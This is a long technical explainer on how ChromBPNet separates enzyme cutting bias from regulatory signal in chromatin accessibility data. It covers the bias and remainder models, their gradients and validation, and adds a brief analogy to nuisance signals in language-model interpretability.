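# Bias factorization in chromatin models, and what it offers for separating nuisance signal when interpreting language models

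## How does an enzyme's preference come to look like biology?

Bias factorization builds a predictive model in two parts when the data mix the thing under study with something that resembles it. The first part, the bias model, learns to predict the data from the unwanted influence alone. The investigator freezes it, trains a second part (the remainder model) on whatever the bias model fails to explain, and then interprets only the remainder model. The name comes from genomics, where *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) used this design for a neural network that predicts where an enzyme will cut DNA. Biologists care about the cuts because they show which parts of the genome are open for use in a cell. But the enzyme's chemistry also makes it cut some sequences more readily than others, and a network that learns to predict the cuts learns those preferences too.

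The enzyme's preferences are an example of nuisance signal, which is variation in the data, or in a model's internal activity, that the investigator is not studying but can mistake for the signal of interest. People who interpret language models also face nuisance signals, such as a word's frequency or its position in a prompt. The genomic case is easier to state exactly, and genomics researchers have already had one long dispute about it.

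### Open chromatin and the enzymes that find it

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn nearby genes up or down. Each one recognises a motif, a short pattern of bases (the four chemical letters A, C, G and T), usually 4 to 25 bases long. Patterns that short occur all over the genome, but a factor binds only a small fraction of them, and that fraction varies between cell types. So finding a motif in the sequence does not show whether a protein is bound there.

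DNA's packaging accounts for part of this. DNA winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes, each of which takes up 147 bases, and DNA together with its packaging is called chromatin. Where nucleosomes cover the DNA, the chromatin is closed and most factors cannot reach their motifs. At the regulatory stretches a cell is using, nucleosomes have loosened or gone, and the chromatin is open. Some factors, called "pioneers", can bind closed chromatin and start to open it, so a stretch's sequence carries information about how open it will be.

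DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both find open chromatin by cutting it with an enzyme. DNase-seq uses DNase I, a nuclease, or enzyme that cuts DNA. *Chromatin accessibility* (Tsompana and Buck, 2014) describes the usual experiment, in which a low dose of the enzyme cuts mainly in stretches free of nucleosomes and so releases the open DNA as fragments. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, a transposase, which cuts the DNA and splices in short adapter sequences in the same step. In both assays, a sequencer reads the ends of the fragments, and software matches each read to its place in the genome. The start of the read marks the base where the enzyme acted, apart from a small fixed shift. Counting these positions over a whole sample gives the number of cuts at each base, and the row of counts along a segment is its profile.

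The profile shows peaks, intervals with many cuts, which mark open chromatin. *Identification of transcription factor binding sites using ATAC-seq* (Li et al., 2019) describes small regions inside the peaks, called footprints, where the cuts drop sharply because a bound protein keeps the enzyme off. One experiment could in principle reveal the footprints of many proteins at once. The main alternative, ChIP-seq, pulls out DNA with an antibody against a single protein and places that protein only to within about 200 bases.

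All this works cleanly if the enzyme cuts every exposed base equally often. *ChromBPNet*, a set of teaching slides by Shcherbina, Pampari and Kundaje, imagines an enzyme that cuts only at C. The example sequence, ACGAAACAATTGAGATACCAAAGTAAGTAT, has thirty bases, with a C at positions 2, 7, 18 and 19. Even if the whole stretch is equally open and no protein touches it, the profile will show spikes at those four positions and nothing elsewhere. The ten uncut bases between positions 7 and 18 could pass for a protein's footprint, since ten bases is an ordinary width for one.

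Real enzymes are far less strict, but their preferences don't average out over thousands of sites. To study a protein's footprint, researchers line up the copies of its motif and average the cuts. The copies have nearly the same bases, so the positions the enzyme cuts often and those it seldom cuts are the same in each, and averaging makes the pattern clearer. Averaging would reduce an error that depended on the day or the laboratory, but not one that depends on sequence, because researchers also chose the sites by sequence.

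### Footprints without a protein

In the early 2010s, footprints seemed to offer a way to discover new motifs. Neph and colleagues reported 289 new motifs from DNase-seq data in 2012. Many left almost identical footprints in human cells and in mouse liver, which seemed to show that evolution had conserved the proteins behind them. He, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Refined DNase-seq protocol and data analysis reveals intrinsic bias*, ran a control that undercut part of this. They looked at DNase I cuts in naked DNA, which has no proteins bound to it, so any dip in cuts there must have another cause.

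For the factor CTCF, naked DNA gave a clearly different pattern from chromatin, so its footprint is real. The androgen receptor's apparent footprint came from the enzyme's cutting preference. At 4,691 sites where ChIP-seq had found the receptor in prostate cancer cells, the cuts formed a convincing footprint, including a gap that matched how the receptor binds DNA. But the same pattern appeared at open motifs with no sign of the receptor, and in naked DNA. The footprint that earlier work had reported for p53 also appeared in naked DNA.

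He and colleagues then measured the preference itself. For each of the 4,096 possible six-base sequences, they divided the number of cuts at its midpoint by the number of times the sequence occurs. The resulting rates varied over more than two orders of magnitude. If a_i is the rate for the six bases around position i, and N is the number of cuts in a fifty-base window around it, their prediction for the cuts at that position is

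n̂_i = N · a_i / Σ_k a_k,

with the sum running over the window. No protein appears anywhere in the formula. It nevertheless reproduced the patterns at androgen receptor and p53 sites, and it failed to reproduce CTCF's.

He and colleagues tried to identify the motif sites where each of 36 factors binds, once by the depth of the footprint and once by counting cuts in a 200-base window. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a truly bound site ranks above an unbound one. For the androgen receptor, counting scored 0.94 and footprint depth scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. Footprint depth did better than counting for only one of the 36 factors, CTCF, and only at false-positive rates below 4%. All 15 of the newly discovered motifs they report on had footprints that correlated strongly with DNase I's own preference. The match between human and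 mouse may therefore arise simply because the same enzyme cut both.

Sung, Guertin and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion by a different approach in *DNase footprint signatures are dictated by factor dynamics and DNA sequence*. They found that factors that stay on the DNA for only seconds, as many do, leave no footprint, even at motifs where they bind. Where a footprint does exist, Sung and colleagues traced the pattern of cuts inside it to the DNA sequence, not to the protein sitting on particular bases.

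Researchers continued to disagree about how much this bias mattered in practice. *On Accounting for Sequence-Specific Bias in Genome-Wide Chromatin Accessibility Experiments* (Madrigal, 2015) found no consensus, because some methods for locating bound proteins improved when they allowed for the bias and others barely improved. *msCentipede* (Raj, Shim and colleagues, 2015) gained very little from information about naked DNA. *XL-DNase-seq* (Oh, Ha and colleagues, 2019) suggests a reason that seems right, which is that a correction can mainly help methods that rely on the shape of the cut profile, since the others have little to correct.

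Researchers kept using footprinting despite the argument over enzyme bias. *Global reference mapping of human transcription factor footprints* (Vierstra, Lazar and colleagues, 2020) calls DNase I's preferences "slight", builds them into a model of how many cuts to expect at each base, and maps about 4.5 million footprints from 243 human samples. *Intrinsic bias estimation for improved analysis of bulk and single-cell chromatin accessibility* (2022) aligned those footprints with an estimate of the enzyme's bias and found two spikes of bias inside them, matching two spikes in the cuts. The fine shape within a footprint is therefore poor evidence about the protein, though the footprint may still be real, since a real dip in cuts can contain the enzyme's pattern. The choice of enzyme also matters. *Reproducible inference of transcription factor footprints in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq datasets* (2019)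 found strong footprints in both assays for only 4 of 20 factors.

### A network that predicts the cuts

Researchers can also train a neural network to predict the profile from the DNA sequence, instead of searching the profile for dips. They then identify which bases the prediction relied on. This can reveal motifs that nobody thought to look for, without defining a footprint in advance. It also makes the shape of the profile, the part of the data that carries the enzyme's preference, central to what the network learns to predict.

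Before they built in any correction, Pampari and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network, one that slides small pattern detectors along the sequence (512 of them in each layer). It takes in 2,114 bases and predicts the cuts in a 1,000-base segment. Its count prediction is a single number for the total cuts in the segment, on a log scale. Its profile prediction is a list of 1,000 probabilities that add up to one and give each base's share of the total. Training lowers a loss with a term for each output, which, leaving out a constant, is

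loss = −Σ_i k_i log p_i + λ (log N − log N̂)²,

where k_i is the observed number of cuts at base i, p_i is the predicted share, N and N̂ are the observed and predicted totals, and λ sets the balance between the terms.

The enzyme's preference affects the counts k_i. Suppose, as a simplification, that the cuts at a base are proportional to its openness o_i times the enzyme's rate a_i for the bases around it. The best possible profile is then p_i = o_i a_i / Σ_j o_j a_j. Both factors depend on the sequence, so the network can learn both, and a network that left the enzyme out would predict worse. The enzyme should affect totals less, because a thousand bases contain many sequences that it cuts readily and many that it doesn't, so the a_i should roughly average out. One segment's total is therefore larger than another's mostly because the segment is more open.

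The uncorrected network made good predictions for K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. On chromosomes excluded from training, predicted and measured totals correlated at 0.70 for ATAC-seq and 0.71 for DNase-seq. Pampari and colleagues compared profiles using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By that measure, the predicted profiles were nearly as close to the measured ones as the noise in the data allows.

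To find out which bases the predictions depended on, they computed contribution scores, which measure how much each base raised or lowered the model's output. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the output for the real sequence with the output for a neutral reference, such as a shuffled copy. It then works back through the layers and divides the whole difference among the bases. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, describe the scores as Shapley values, which in game theory divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Since the network has two outputs, each base gets one score for counts and another for the profile.

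Each of these scores applies to one base in one sequence. To find motifs, an algorithm called TF-MoDISco collects short, high-scoring stretches from many sequences, aligns and clusters similar ones, and averages each cluster into a pattern. Researchers can then compare the pattern with catalogues of known motifs and check whether its sites coincide with ChIP-seq data for a known protein.

### Two readings of one model

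Pampari and colleagues ran this procedure on 30,000 randomly chosen ATAC-seq peaks from K562, separately for the two kinds of score. The count scores produced clean motifs for factors already known to drive open chromatin in these cells, including GATA-TAL, CTCF, SP1 and NFYB.

The profile scores looked quite different from the count scores, though both came from the same model and the same DNA. At individual peaks, SP1 motifs that had stood out in the count scores were weaker, and high scores appeared on bases that fitted no known motif. Over the whole set, several profile motifs matched no known factor, and the rest were rarer and distorted. The top-ranking spurious motifs strongly resembled the sequence that Tn5 cuts most readily. The problem was, if anything, clearer in GM12878, a line of human blood cells, where Pampari and colleagues write that Tn5 motifs "dominated" the uncorrected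 profile scores.

DNase I's preference affected the model less than Tn5's did. In the K562 DNase-seq model, the profile and count motifs were similar, and only one motif matched the enzyme's preference. That motif appeared only in the profile scores, and it was less common and less influential than Tn5's motif in the ATAC-seq model. Its absence from the count scores fits the averaging argument about totals, and Pampari and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that enzyme preference does not affect total counts in peaks.

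Someone who knew nothing of Tn5 could easily have mistaken the leading profile motif for the motif of an undiscovered transcription factor. It is common, its scores are high, and it would presumably appear again in any other cell type assayed with ATAC-seq. Replication would have strengthened the mistake, much as the mouse data did for the DNase I footprints. The network's accuracy doesn't guard against the mistake, since the network is accurate partly because it learned the enzyme's preference. The mistake is to treat contribution scores that correctly describe the model as if they also described the cell.

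McAnany and colleagues show the same thing in more detail in fruit fly embryos. Their method computes a separate set of contribution scores for every position in the predicted profile, which shows how far each base's influence reaches. In an uncorrected ATAC-seq model, Tn5's preference appears as a strong band of influence within about ten bases of each cut. The band overshadows three motifs for Zelda, a pioneer factor, which appear as faint stripes across hundreds of bases. The same problem arose with MNase, an enzyme that biologists use to map nucleosomes and that favours sequences rich in A and T. The uncorrected MNase model had learned real motifs, but they were hard to distinguish from the many that reflected the enzyme's preference.

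### The same worry about language models

A language model turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token and layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers interpret it as something the model represents. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction among the activations, used to read off one property, such as whether a sentence is true. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out some behaviour, usually based on ablation, which means removing or replacing a component and seeing how the output changes. With all three, researchers might mistake token frequency, position or format for meaning. A feature that looks like "legal language" might respond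 mainly to a handful of tokens that are frequent in contracts, a truth probe might detect the format of the prompts used for true sentences, and part of a circuit's apparent effect might come from word position. Tn5's preference can mislead researchers in much the same way, but it comes from the measurement and the cell doesn't use it, whereas a language model may actually use token frequency, position and format in its computation.

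## How does ChromBPNet separate the enzyme from the regulatory sequence?

DNase I and Tn5 also cut closed chromatin, though far less often than open chromatin. Few transcription factors bind to closed chromatin, so the pattern of cuts there mostly reflects which sequences the enzyme prefers. Pampari and colleagues train their bias model on those cuts so that it learns the enzyme's preferences and little about transcription factor binding.

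### Learning the enzyme from closed chromatin

To choose training regions for the bias model, Pampari and colleagues divide the genome into overlapping windows of 2,114 bases and discard any that overlap a peak or a stretch known to give unreliable reads. From the rest, they choose twice as many windows as there are peaks. They match these windows to the peaks in GC content, the proportion of bases that are G or C, so that the bias model trains on roughly the same mix of sequences that it will later be applied to in peaks.

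Some of the chosen windows may still contain protein-bound, weakly open chromatin that did not qualify as a peak. Pampari and colleagues therefore limit the number of cuts a background window can have. They find the cut count that only 1% of peaks fall below, multiply it by a fraction less than one, and drop every background window with more cuts than that. If only 1% of peaks had fewer than 100 cuts and the fraction were 0.8, the limit would be 80 cuts.

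The position of each cut must also be exact to the base. Tn5 works as a pair of molecules and inserts its two adapters nine bases apart, so software shifts each read to the centre of the pair, usually by +4 bases on one strand of the DNA and −5 on the other. Pampari and colleagues found that these shifts leave the cuts on the two strands misaligned by one base, which causes a simple network trained on the combined cuts to learn a distorted version of Tn5's motif. They therefore use shifts of +4 and −4.

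The bias model has the same inputs and outputs as the uncorrected network, but it is much smaller. Its first layer has 128 filters, or pattern detectors, each 21 bases wide. Four more layers of 128 filters follow, and each filter in them combines three positions from the layer below. These layers are dilated, meaning that the three positions are spaced apart, and the spacing doubles from layer to layer: 2, 4, 8 and 16 bases. Each layer widens the field of view by twice its spacing, so a unit in the top layer depends on

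21 + 2 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 81 bases.

Pampari and colleagues give the top layer's receptive field as 81 bases in their methods but 100 in their main text. A final filter, 75 positions wide, turns that layer's output into a profile, so each predicted share can depend on up to 155 bases.

The remainder model has the same architecture, but with 512 filters per layer and eight dilated layers, with spacings from 2 to 256. The same sum gives a receptive field of 1,041 bases, or 1,115 with the last filter. Predicting 1,000 positions therefore requires another 1,114 bases, 557 on each side, which is why the input is 2,114 bases long.

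| | Bias model | Remainder model |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | 2,114 bases | 2,114 bases |
| Output length | 1,000 bases | 1,000 bases |
| Filters per layer | 128 | 512 |
| Dilated layers | 4 | 8 |
| Field of view before the last filter | 81 bases | 1,041 bases |

An enzyme touches only a short stretch of DNA, so the bias model can learn its preference from a short field of view. This also keeps the model from learning how motifs hundreds of bases apart work together. But a single protein's motif fits easily within the 81-base view, so the model could still learn it. A simpler model, such as a table of rates for six-base sequences, would be less likely to do so, but it would probably miss part of the enzyme's preference. Even for DNase I, the milder case, Pampari and colleagues found several variants of the preferred sequence and concluded that a single motif can't represent them all.

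The researchers have to check what the bias model has learned, so they compute its contribution scores for counts and for the profile, and use TF-MoDISco to collect the motifs from each set. If a transcription factor motif appears in either set, they lower the fraction, which removes the background windows with the most cuts, and train the model again. They start with a fraction of 0.8 and stop when the profile scores show only the enzyme's motifs and simple repetitive patterns, and neither set contains a transcription factor motif.

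*Bias model training* (Pampari, 2024), part of the software's documentation, lists three conditions for a usable bias model. The model must have learned the enzyme's motif, it must not have learned any transcription factor's motif, and its training windows must have GC content similar to that of peaks. The last two conditions can conflict. Lowering the ceiling on read counts removes windows where proteins may be bound, but the remaining windows may no longer match the peaks in GC content. If they don't, the bias model learns a general preference for A and T and applies it to the peaks.

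The network's structure does not limit it to learning bias, and a small network trained on peaks would also learn the most common protein motifs. According to the release notes for Schreiber's *bpnet lite*, an independent, pared-down implementation, an earlier default accidentally trained the bias model on peaks when the user had not specified any regions. The only guidance in *ChromBPNet-lite*, another pared-down implementation, on training your own bias model is "Don't do it without supervision."

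Most users don't need to train their own bias model, because one model can serve other experiments done with the same protocol. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, studied 203 fetal cell types from 12 organs. They trained one bias model with the fraction set to 0.4, checked that it had learned Tn5's motifs and no transcription factor's, and used it for every cell type. One model can work for all of them because the enzyme is the same in every cell, while the active transcription factors differ.

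### Freezing and scaling

Freezing the bias model means fixing its weights, so that later training cannot change them. One adjustment comes first. The bias model has trained only on windows with few cuts, perhaps from a different experiment, so its totals will be on the wrong scale for the new data. Pampari and colleagues multiply its predicted count by a constant,

γ = exp( mean of [log(N + 1) − log(N_bias + 1)] ),

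where N is the observed total in a segment, N_bias is the bias model's prediction, and the mean runs over the segments in the training and validation data. If the observed totals are typically four times the predicted ones, γ is about 4. In the preprint the two logarithms are the other way round, which would give a quarter instead of four. That must be a slip, because the purpose, as *ChromBPNet-lite* explains it, is to bring the bias model's counts up or down to the sample's sequencing depth.

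This constant changes only the total, not the shape of the bias profile. McAnany and colleagues allow more adjustment in their version of the design. Before training the remainder model, they fit a small transformation to each output of the frozen bias model so that its predictions better match the new data.

### Combining the two predictions

Each model produces 1,000 numbers called logits, which are unnormalised scores for the positions in the segment. A function called softmax turns logits into shares by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. ChromBPNet adds the two models' logits position by position and then applies the softmax once. If b_i is the bias model's logit at position i and r_i is the remainder model's, the predicted share of the cuts is

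p_i = exp(b_i + r_i) / Σ_j exp(b_j + r_j).

Now let β_i be the share that the bias model would predict alone, and ρ_i the share that the remainder model would predict alone. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

p_i = β_i ρ_i / Σ_j β_j ρ_j.

Multiplying the two sets of probabilities position by position and dividing by the total gives probabilities that add up to one. The product has the same form as openness times the enzyme's rate, with ρ_i standing for openness and β_i for the rate.

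The counts combine differently. Each model predicts the logarithm of a total, and ChromBPNet combines the two by log-sum-exp, which means taking the exponential of each, adding, and taking the logarithm again:

log N̂ = log( exp(log N_b) + exp(log N_r) ) = log(N_b + N_r).

Here N_b is the bias model's total after scaling, and N_r is the remainder model's total. (The software uses log(1 + N) instead of log N, which makes no practical difference.) The combined prediction is the sum of the two totals, so if the bias model predicts 50 cuts and the remainder model predicts 450, the combined prediction is 500. Adding the logarithms, as the profile rule does with logits, would multiply the totals and give 22,500.

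N_b can be read as the number of cuts a stretch would receive if it were closed, and N_r as the number its openness adds. Neither total can be negative, so the remainder model can raise the prediction above N_b but cannot lower it below N_b. A γ that is much too large would therefore cause errors that further training could not remove.

*DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* (Cakmakci and Li, 2026) states both rules in this form. The ChromBPNet preprint gives the same rule for counts, but its formula for the profile is the product β_i ρ_i, whose values don't add up to one. The two papers describe the same layers, filters and order of training. No journal version seems to have replaced the preprint, and the ChromBPNet documentation still listed it as the paper to cite in mid-2026.

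### What the remainder model has left to learn

The remainder model starts with random weights and trains on ten peaks for every background window. Pampari and colleagues randomly shift each peak by up to 500 bases in either direction, presumably so that the network cannot rely on the summit being in the middle. Training stops once the validation loss has not improved for five rounds.

The loss is the same as for the uncorrected network. The gradient of its profile term, −Σ_i k_i log p_i, shows how the frozen bias model affects what the remainder model learns. Substituting the formula for p_i, and using the fact that the observed cuts k_i add up to N, gives

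loss = −Σ_i k_i (b_i + r_i) + N log Σ_j exp(b_j + r_j).

To find how the loss changes with one remainder logit r_i, differentiate the two parts. The first gives −k_i. The second gives N times exp(b_i + r_i) / Σ_j exp(b_j + r_j), which is N p_i. With q_i = k_i / N for the observed share, the result is

∂loss/∂r_i = N p_i − k_i = N (p_i − q_i).

The gradient is the predicted share minus the observed share, times the total number of cuts. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so r_i rises where the combined model predicts too few cuts and falls where it predicts too many.

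Suppose the remainder model's logits all start equal, so they don't affect the shape. Then p_i = β_i, and the gradient is N (β_i − q_i). The gradient is zero wherever the bias model already predicts the observed share, so that position contributes nothing to the remainder model's update. At the androgen receptor's sites, for example, naked DNA shows the same pattern of cuts as chromatin. A good bias model would account for nearly all of that pattern, leaving the remainder model almost nothing to learn about its shape.

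In real data the gradient is never exactly zero, because the observed shares contain chance variation. The sequence can't predict this variation, so its contribution to the gradient mostly cancels out over many segments. But an enzyme preference that the bias model has missed recurs wherever the same bases recur, so the remainder model, which has ample capacity with 512 filters, learns it and the separation is incomplete.

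The factor N gives more weight to segments with more cuts. Cakmakci and Li show the same weighting by writing the profile loss as the total count times a cross-entropy, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another. Pampari and colleagues set λ, the weight on the count term, to a tenth of the median total count, which should keep the count and profile terms in proportion when one experiment has many more cuts than another.

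The count term behaves similarly. Its gradient with respect to log N_r contains the factor N_r / (N_b + N_r), which is the remainder model's share of the predicted total. If the bias model supplies 90% of the predicted cuts in a segment, the gradient with respect to the remainder model's log count is a tenth of what the same error would produce without the bias model.

The gradient also shows why the bias model has to stay frozen. The loss depends on b_i and r_i only through their sum. If both networks could change, a preference for some sequence could move from one to the other, with b_i falling and r_i rising by the same amount, and neither the prediction nor the loss would change. The data would then give no reason to prefer one division over another. Once b_i is fixed, only one set of remainder shares gives the best fit. (A constant added to every r_i changes nothing, because the softmax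 cancels it.)

### An example with four positions

For example, in a segment of four positions with 1,000 cuts, the bias model might predict from the sequence alone that the enzyme makes half of its cuts at position 1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias share β_i | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Observed share q_i | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Observed ÷ bias | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
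| Remainder share ρ_i | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First gradient, with the bias model | −100 | +150 | −25 | −25 |
| First gradient, without it | −350 | +150 | +100 | +100 |

The spike at position 1 stands out most in the observed shares. The enzyme should have cut position 2 twice as often as position 3 or 4, but it cut there slightly less often. Few people would call such a small dip a footprint from the observed shares alone.

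Dividing each observed share by its bias share gives 1.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2, which add up to 4. Dividing these by 4 gives the best-fitting remainder shares: 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The spike is gone, and position 2 now has a third as many cuts as each of its neighbours, which is what a footprint should look like. As a check, multiplying the bias and remainder shares gives 0.15, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375, and dividing these by their sum, 0.25, returns the observed shares.

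The last two rows of the table give the gradient at the first step of training, when the remainder logits are all equal. Without a bias model, the network starts with a share of 0.25 at every position, and the gradient is by far the largest at position 1. The network would learn first, and most strongly, that the bases around position 1 attract cuts, which is a property of the enzyme. With the bias model, the gradient is largest at position 2, where something has kept the enzyme away. Position 1 still has a gradient of −100 because the cuts missing from position 2 raise all the other shares by a fifth, which adds 0.1 to position 1's share of 0.5. Once the remainder shares reach 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, all four gradients are zero.

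ChromBPNet approximates this division on average, without dividing the data directly. Its remainder model has to predict r_i from the sequence, using the same weights for every segment in the genome, so it can reproduce only patterns that recur with the sequence and doesn't copy the noise at each site. Direct division would amplify that noise, because many positions in a real segment have no cuts, and a single chance cut at a base the enzyme rarely chooses would become a large value.

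### Disconnecting the bias model

After training, the combined model predicts the measured cuts, including the effect of the enzyme's preferences. To correct for that effect, Pampari and colleagues predict with the remainder model alone. The corrected profile is the softmax of the r_i, and the corrected total is N_r. In the four-position example, the corrected profile would be 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

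Pampari and colleagues also compute the contribution scores from the remainder model alone. For the profile, DeepLIFT gives each base a separate contribution to each of the 1,000 positions. They average these into one score per base, weighting each position's contribution by that position's predicted share. Disconnecting the bias model therefore removes its contributions from the scores and stops the weights from favouring the positions that the enzyme prefers.

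ENCODE, a consortium that maps the working parts of the genome, has released ChromBPNet models for 1,512 experiments. Each experiment has separate files for the combined model, the remainder model and the scaled bias model. The instructions are to use the remainder model "for all biological discovery" because, according to the *bpnet lite* documentation, the combined model reproduces the experiment "bias and all".

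Removing the bias model also changes the total, because N_b drops out of it. This shouldn't matter much in peaks, where the bias model's totals had almost no correlation with the measured totals (−0.16 for ATAC-seq). For the same reason, the Greenleaf Lab uses totals from the combined model, which includes the bias model, in its published analysis notes for the fetal cell atlas.

The corrected profile predicts where an enzyme with no sequence preferences would cut. No such enzyme exists, so researchers can't compare the prediction directly with an experiment, and accuracy on unseen chromosomes tests only the combined model. They can test whether the remainder model still responds to the enzyme's motif. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin* describes such a test on models of mouse blood vessels. The researchers disconnected the bias model and inserted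 Tn5's preferred sequences into random stretches of genome. They retrained the model if any base's share of the predicted cuts exceeded 0.002, which is twice the share each base would have in a flat profile over 1,000 bases.

Retraining until a model passes suggests that the correction sometimes fails at first, even with a bias model that works elsewhere. The gradient argument describes the best possible fit, but a network that starts from random weights and stops training early may not reach it.

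### What has to be true for this to work

Adding logits assumes that the enzyme's preference and the openness of the DNA multiply, with no interaction between them. A given sequence gets one value of b_i, whether or not a protein is bound there. Suppose a protein bends the DNA when it binds, so that the enzyme readily cuts a base it would otherwise avoid. No single b_i can be right both with and without the protein. The remainder model would learn the difference, which would then appear as part of the protein's footprint. In a sense it belongs there, since the protein caused it, but it would be wrong to conclude that this base is more exposed than the others.

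The design also assumes that the enzyme has the same preference in open and closed chromatin, because the bias model learns the preference from closed chromatin and predicts it in open chromatin. Pampari and colleagues have some evidence on how much the preference depends on the state of the DNA. They trained a second Tn5 bias model on cuts in naked DNA, using the peak sequences. It learned a stronger preference for A and T at particular positions than the model trained on closed chromatin, and correcting with it left a strong G and C pattern in the remainder model's motifs. Bias models trained on closed chromatin from two different cell lines showed no visible difference in their motifs.

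The enzyme's preference appears to be stable across cell types, but not between naked DNA and chromatin. The naked-DNA cuts came from a separate experiment, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the result is evidence against treating the preference as a fixed property of the enzyme. Open chromatin lies between naked DNA and tightly packed DNA, and the better results with closed chromatin suggest that closed chromatin is similar enough to stand in for the peaks, though they don't show that the preference is exactly the same in both.

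## How well does the separation work?

Prediction accuracy can't show whether the remainder model is free of the enzyme's preference. In K562, the combined model and the uncorrected network predicted the cuts equally well. In *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution*, Chandra, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 90 mouse immune cell types with three different frozen bias models and with none, and all four versions predicted accessibility about equally well. The informative checks therefore test whether the remainder model alone still responds to the enzyme's motifs and whether its other responses fit known biology.

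### Motifs in the contribution scores

Pampari and colleagues computed profile contribution scores for 30,000 randomly chosen ATAC-seq peaks from GM12878 and used TF-MoDISco to collect the motifs. Tn5's motifs, which dominate the uncorrected scores, did not appear in the remainder model's scores. The motifs of transcription factors known to be important in these cells stood out instead. DNase I's motifs also disappeared from the corrected DNase-seq models.

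A correction that removed too much would also remove Tn5's motifs, so their absence alone doesn't rule out overcorrection. The count scores are a useful reference because they contained no enzyme motifs to begin with, so they show which transcription factor motifs to expect. If the bias model had absorbed one of those motifs, that motif should have become weaker in the corrected profile scores. Pampari and colleagues found instead that the corrected profile scores and the count scores were consistent.

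For example, at one peak on chromosome 20, the uncorrected scores highlighted a CTCF motif along with many bases that matched no known factor. The corrected scores highlighted the CTCF motif and two ZBTB7A motifs, whose weak negative scores had been impossible to make out before. The corrected profile also showed a footprint that fit closely around the CTCF motif. Tn5's uneven cutting had obscured this footprint in the measured profile.

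However, TF-MoDISco can only find patterns that recur and score highly. For this check, it clustered 50,000 short stretches of DNA. A weak remnant of Tn5's preference, spread across many different sequences, might not form a cluster.

### Inserting motifs into random sequences

Pampari and colleagues also tested the models on artificial DNA. They placed a motif in the middle of many background sequences with the same GC content as the peaks, predicted a profile for each sequence and for its reverse complement (the same DNA read from the other strand), and averaged the predictions. This average, which they call a marginal footprint, shows the effect of the motif itself because the surrounding bases vary while the motif stays the same.

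Tn5's preferred sequences produced strong marginal footprints in the uncorrected predictions and essentially none in the corrected ones. DNase I's preferred sequences produced far weaker footprints before correction, and these also essentially disappeared. After correction, transcription factor footprints also lost a jagged pattern that had closely matched the bias model's prediction for the same motifs.

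GATA1 served as a negative control. GM12878 cells don't express GATA factors, so the GATA1 motif should have no footprint in them. The uncorrected model nevertheless predicted one, identical to the bias model's prediction for that motif, and correction removed it. This is better evidence than the disappearance of Tn5's motifs, because the expected result comes from gene expression data, which the models are not given. The uncorrected model's footprint also reproduces the mistake researchers had made with the androgen receptor, when they mistook the enzyme's pattern at a motif for a sign of a bound protein.

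In K562 cells, which express GATA1, the corrected model predicts a footprint at the combined GATA1-TAL1 motif, so the correction does not erase every GATA footprint. Pampari and colleagues found similar agreement with expression for HNF4A in liver cancer cells and for POU5F1-SOX2 in embryonic stem cells. The shapes of the uncorrected ATAC-seq footprints did not differ between cell types in this way.

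These tests still examine the model, not the cell, so inserting motifs cannot show, for instance, whether part of a corrected footprint comes from a protein bending the DNA. Passing is also weaker evidence when researchers use the test to decide which models to keep. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin and disease risk* retrained any model that still responded to Tn5's motif, so the fact that its final models passed is not independent evidence that the method works.

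### Influence at each position

McAnany and colleagues used PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution) to find Tn5's band of influence in fruit fly embryos. For every output position j, PISA divides the model's logit among the input bases i and records each base's share as P(i→j). In the resulting grid, short-range effects lie near the diagonal, where i and j are close, and a base that opens a wide stretch of chromatin appears as a long vertical stripe.

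McAnany and colleagues drew these grids as heatmaps for an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity) of the fruit fly gene *sog*. The uncorrected model's heatmap had both Tn5's band along the diagonal and the fainter Zelda stripes. The bias model's heatmap had only the band, and the remainder model's had only the stripes, the widest of which covered about 800 bases.

To go beyond one enhancer, they averaged the scores at each distance from the diagonal:

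BAT(Δ) = mean over i of P(i→i+Δ).

BAT stands for "base attribution total". The uncorrected model and the bias model both had a large spike within about ten bases of zero, and the remainder model had none. The check doesn't depend on clustering, so it can detect leftover bias that never forms a recognisable motif. But as defined, it averages positive and negative scores together, so opposite effects at the same distance could cancel.

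The two models' logits add, and so do contribution scores of this kind, so the uncorrected heatmap should be the sum of the other two. The remainder model could still have had its own band if it had learned some of Tn5's preference that the bias model missed, but it apparently hadn't, at least at this enhancer.

A missing band would be a bad sign if the correction had removed all short-range effects, since proteins have those too, but one survived. Repeats of the bases C and A produce a dip about 50 bases wide in the corrected profile, with a slight rise on either side. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 of these repeats with random bases and predicted again, the dip flattened while the total number of cuts hardly changed. Earlier experiments had linked such repeats to stronger transcription factor binding, so the dip may well be biological. However, the Tn5 bias model had also learned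 a CA-repeat motif. McAnany and colleagues consider the two distinct, but their evidence comes from the models, so ruling out leftover bias would take a laboratory test.

### Two enzymes on the same chromatin

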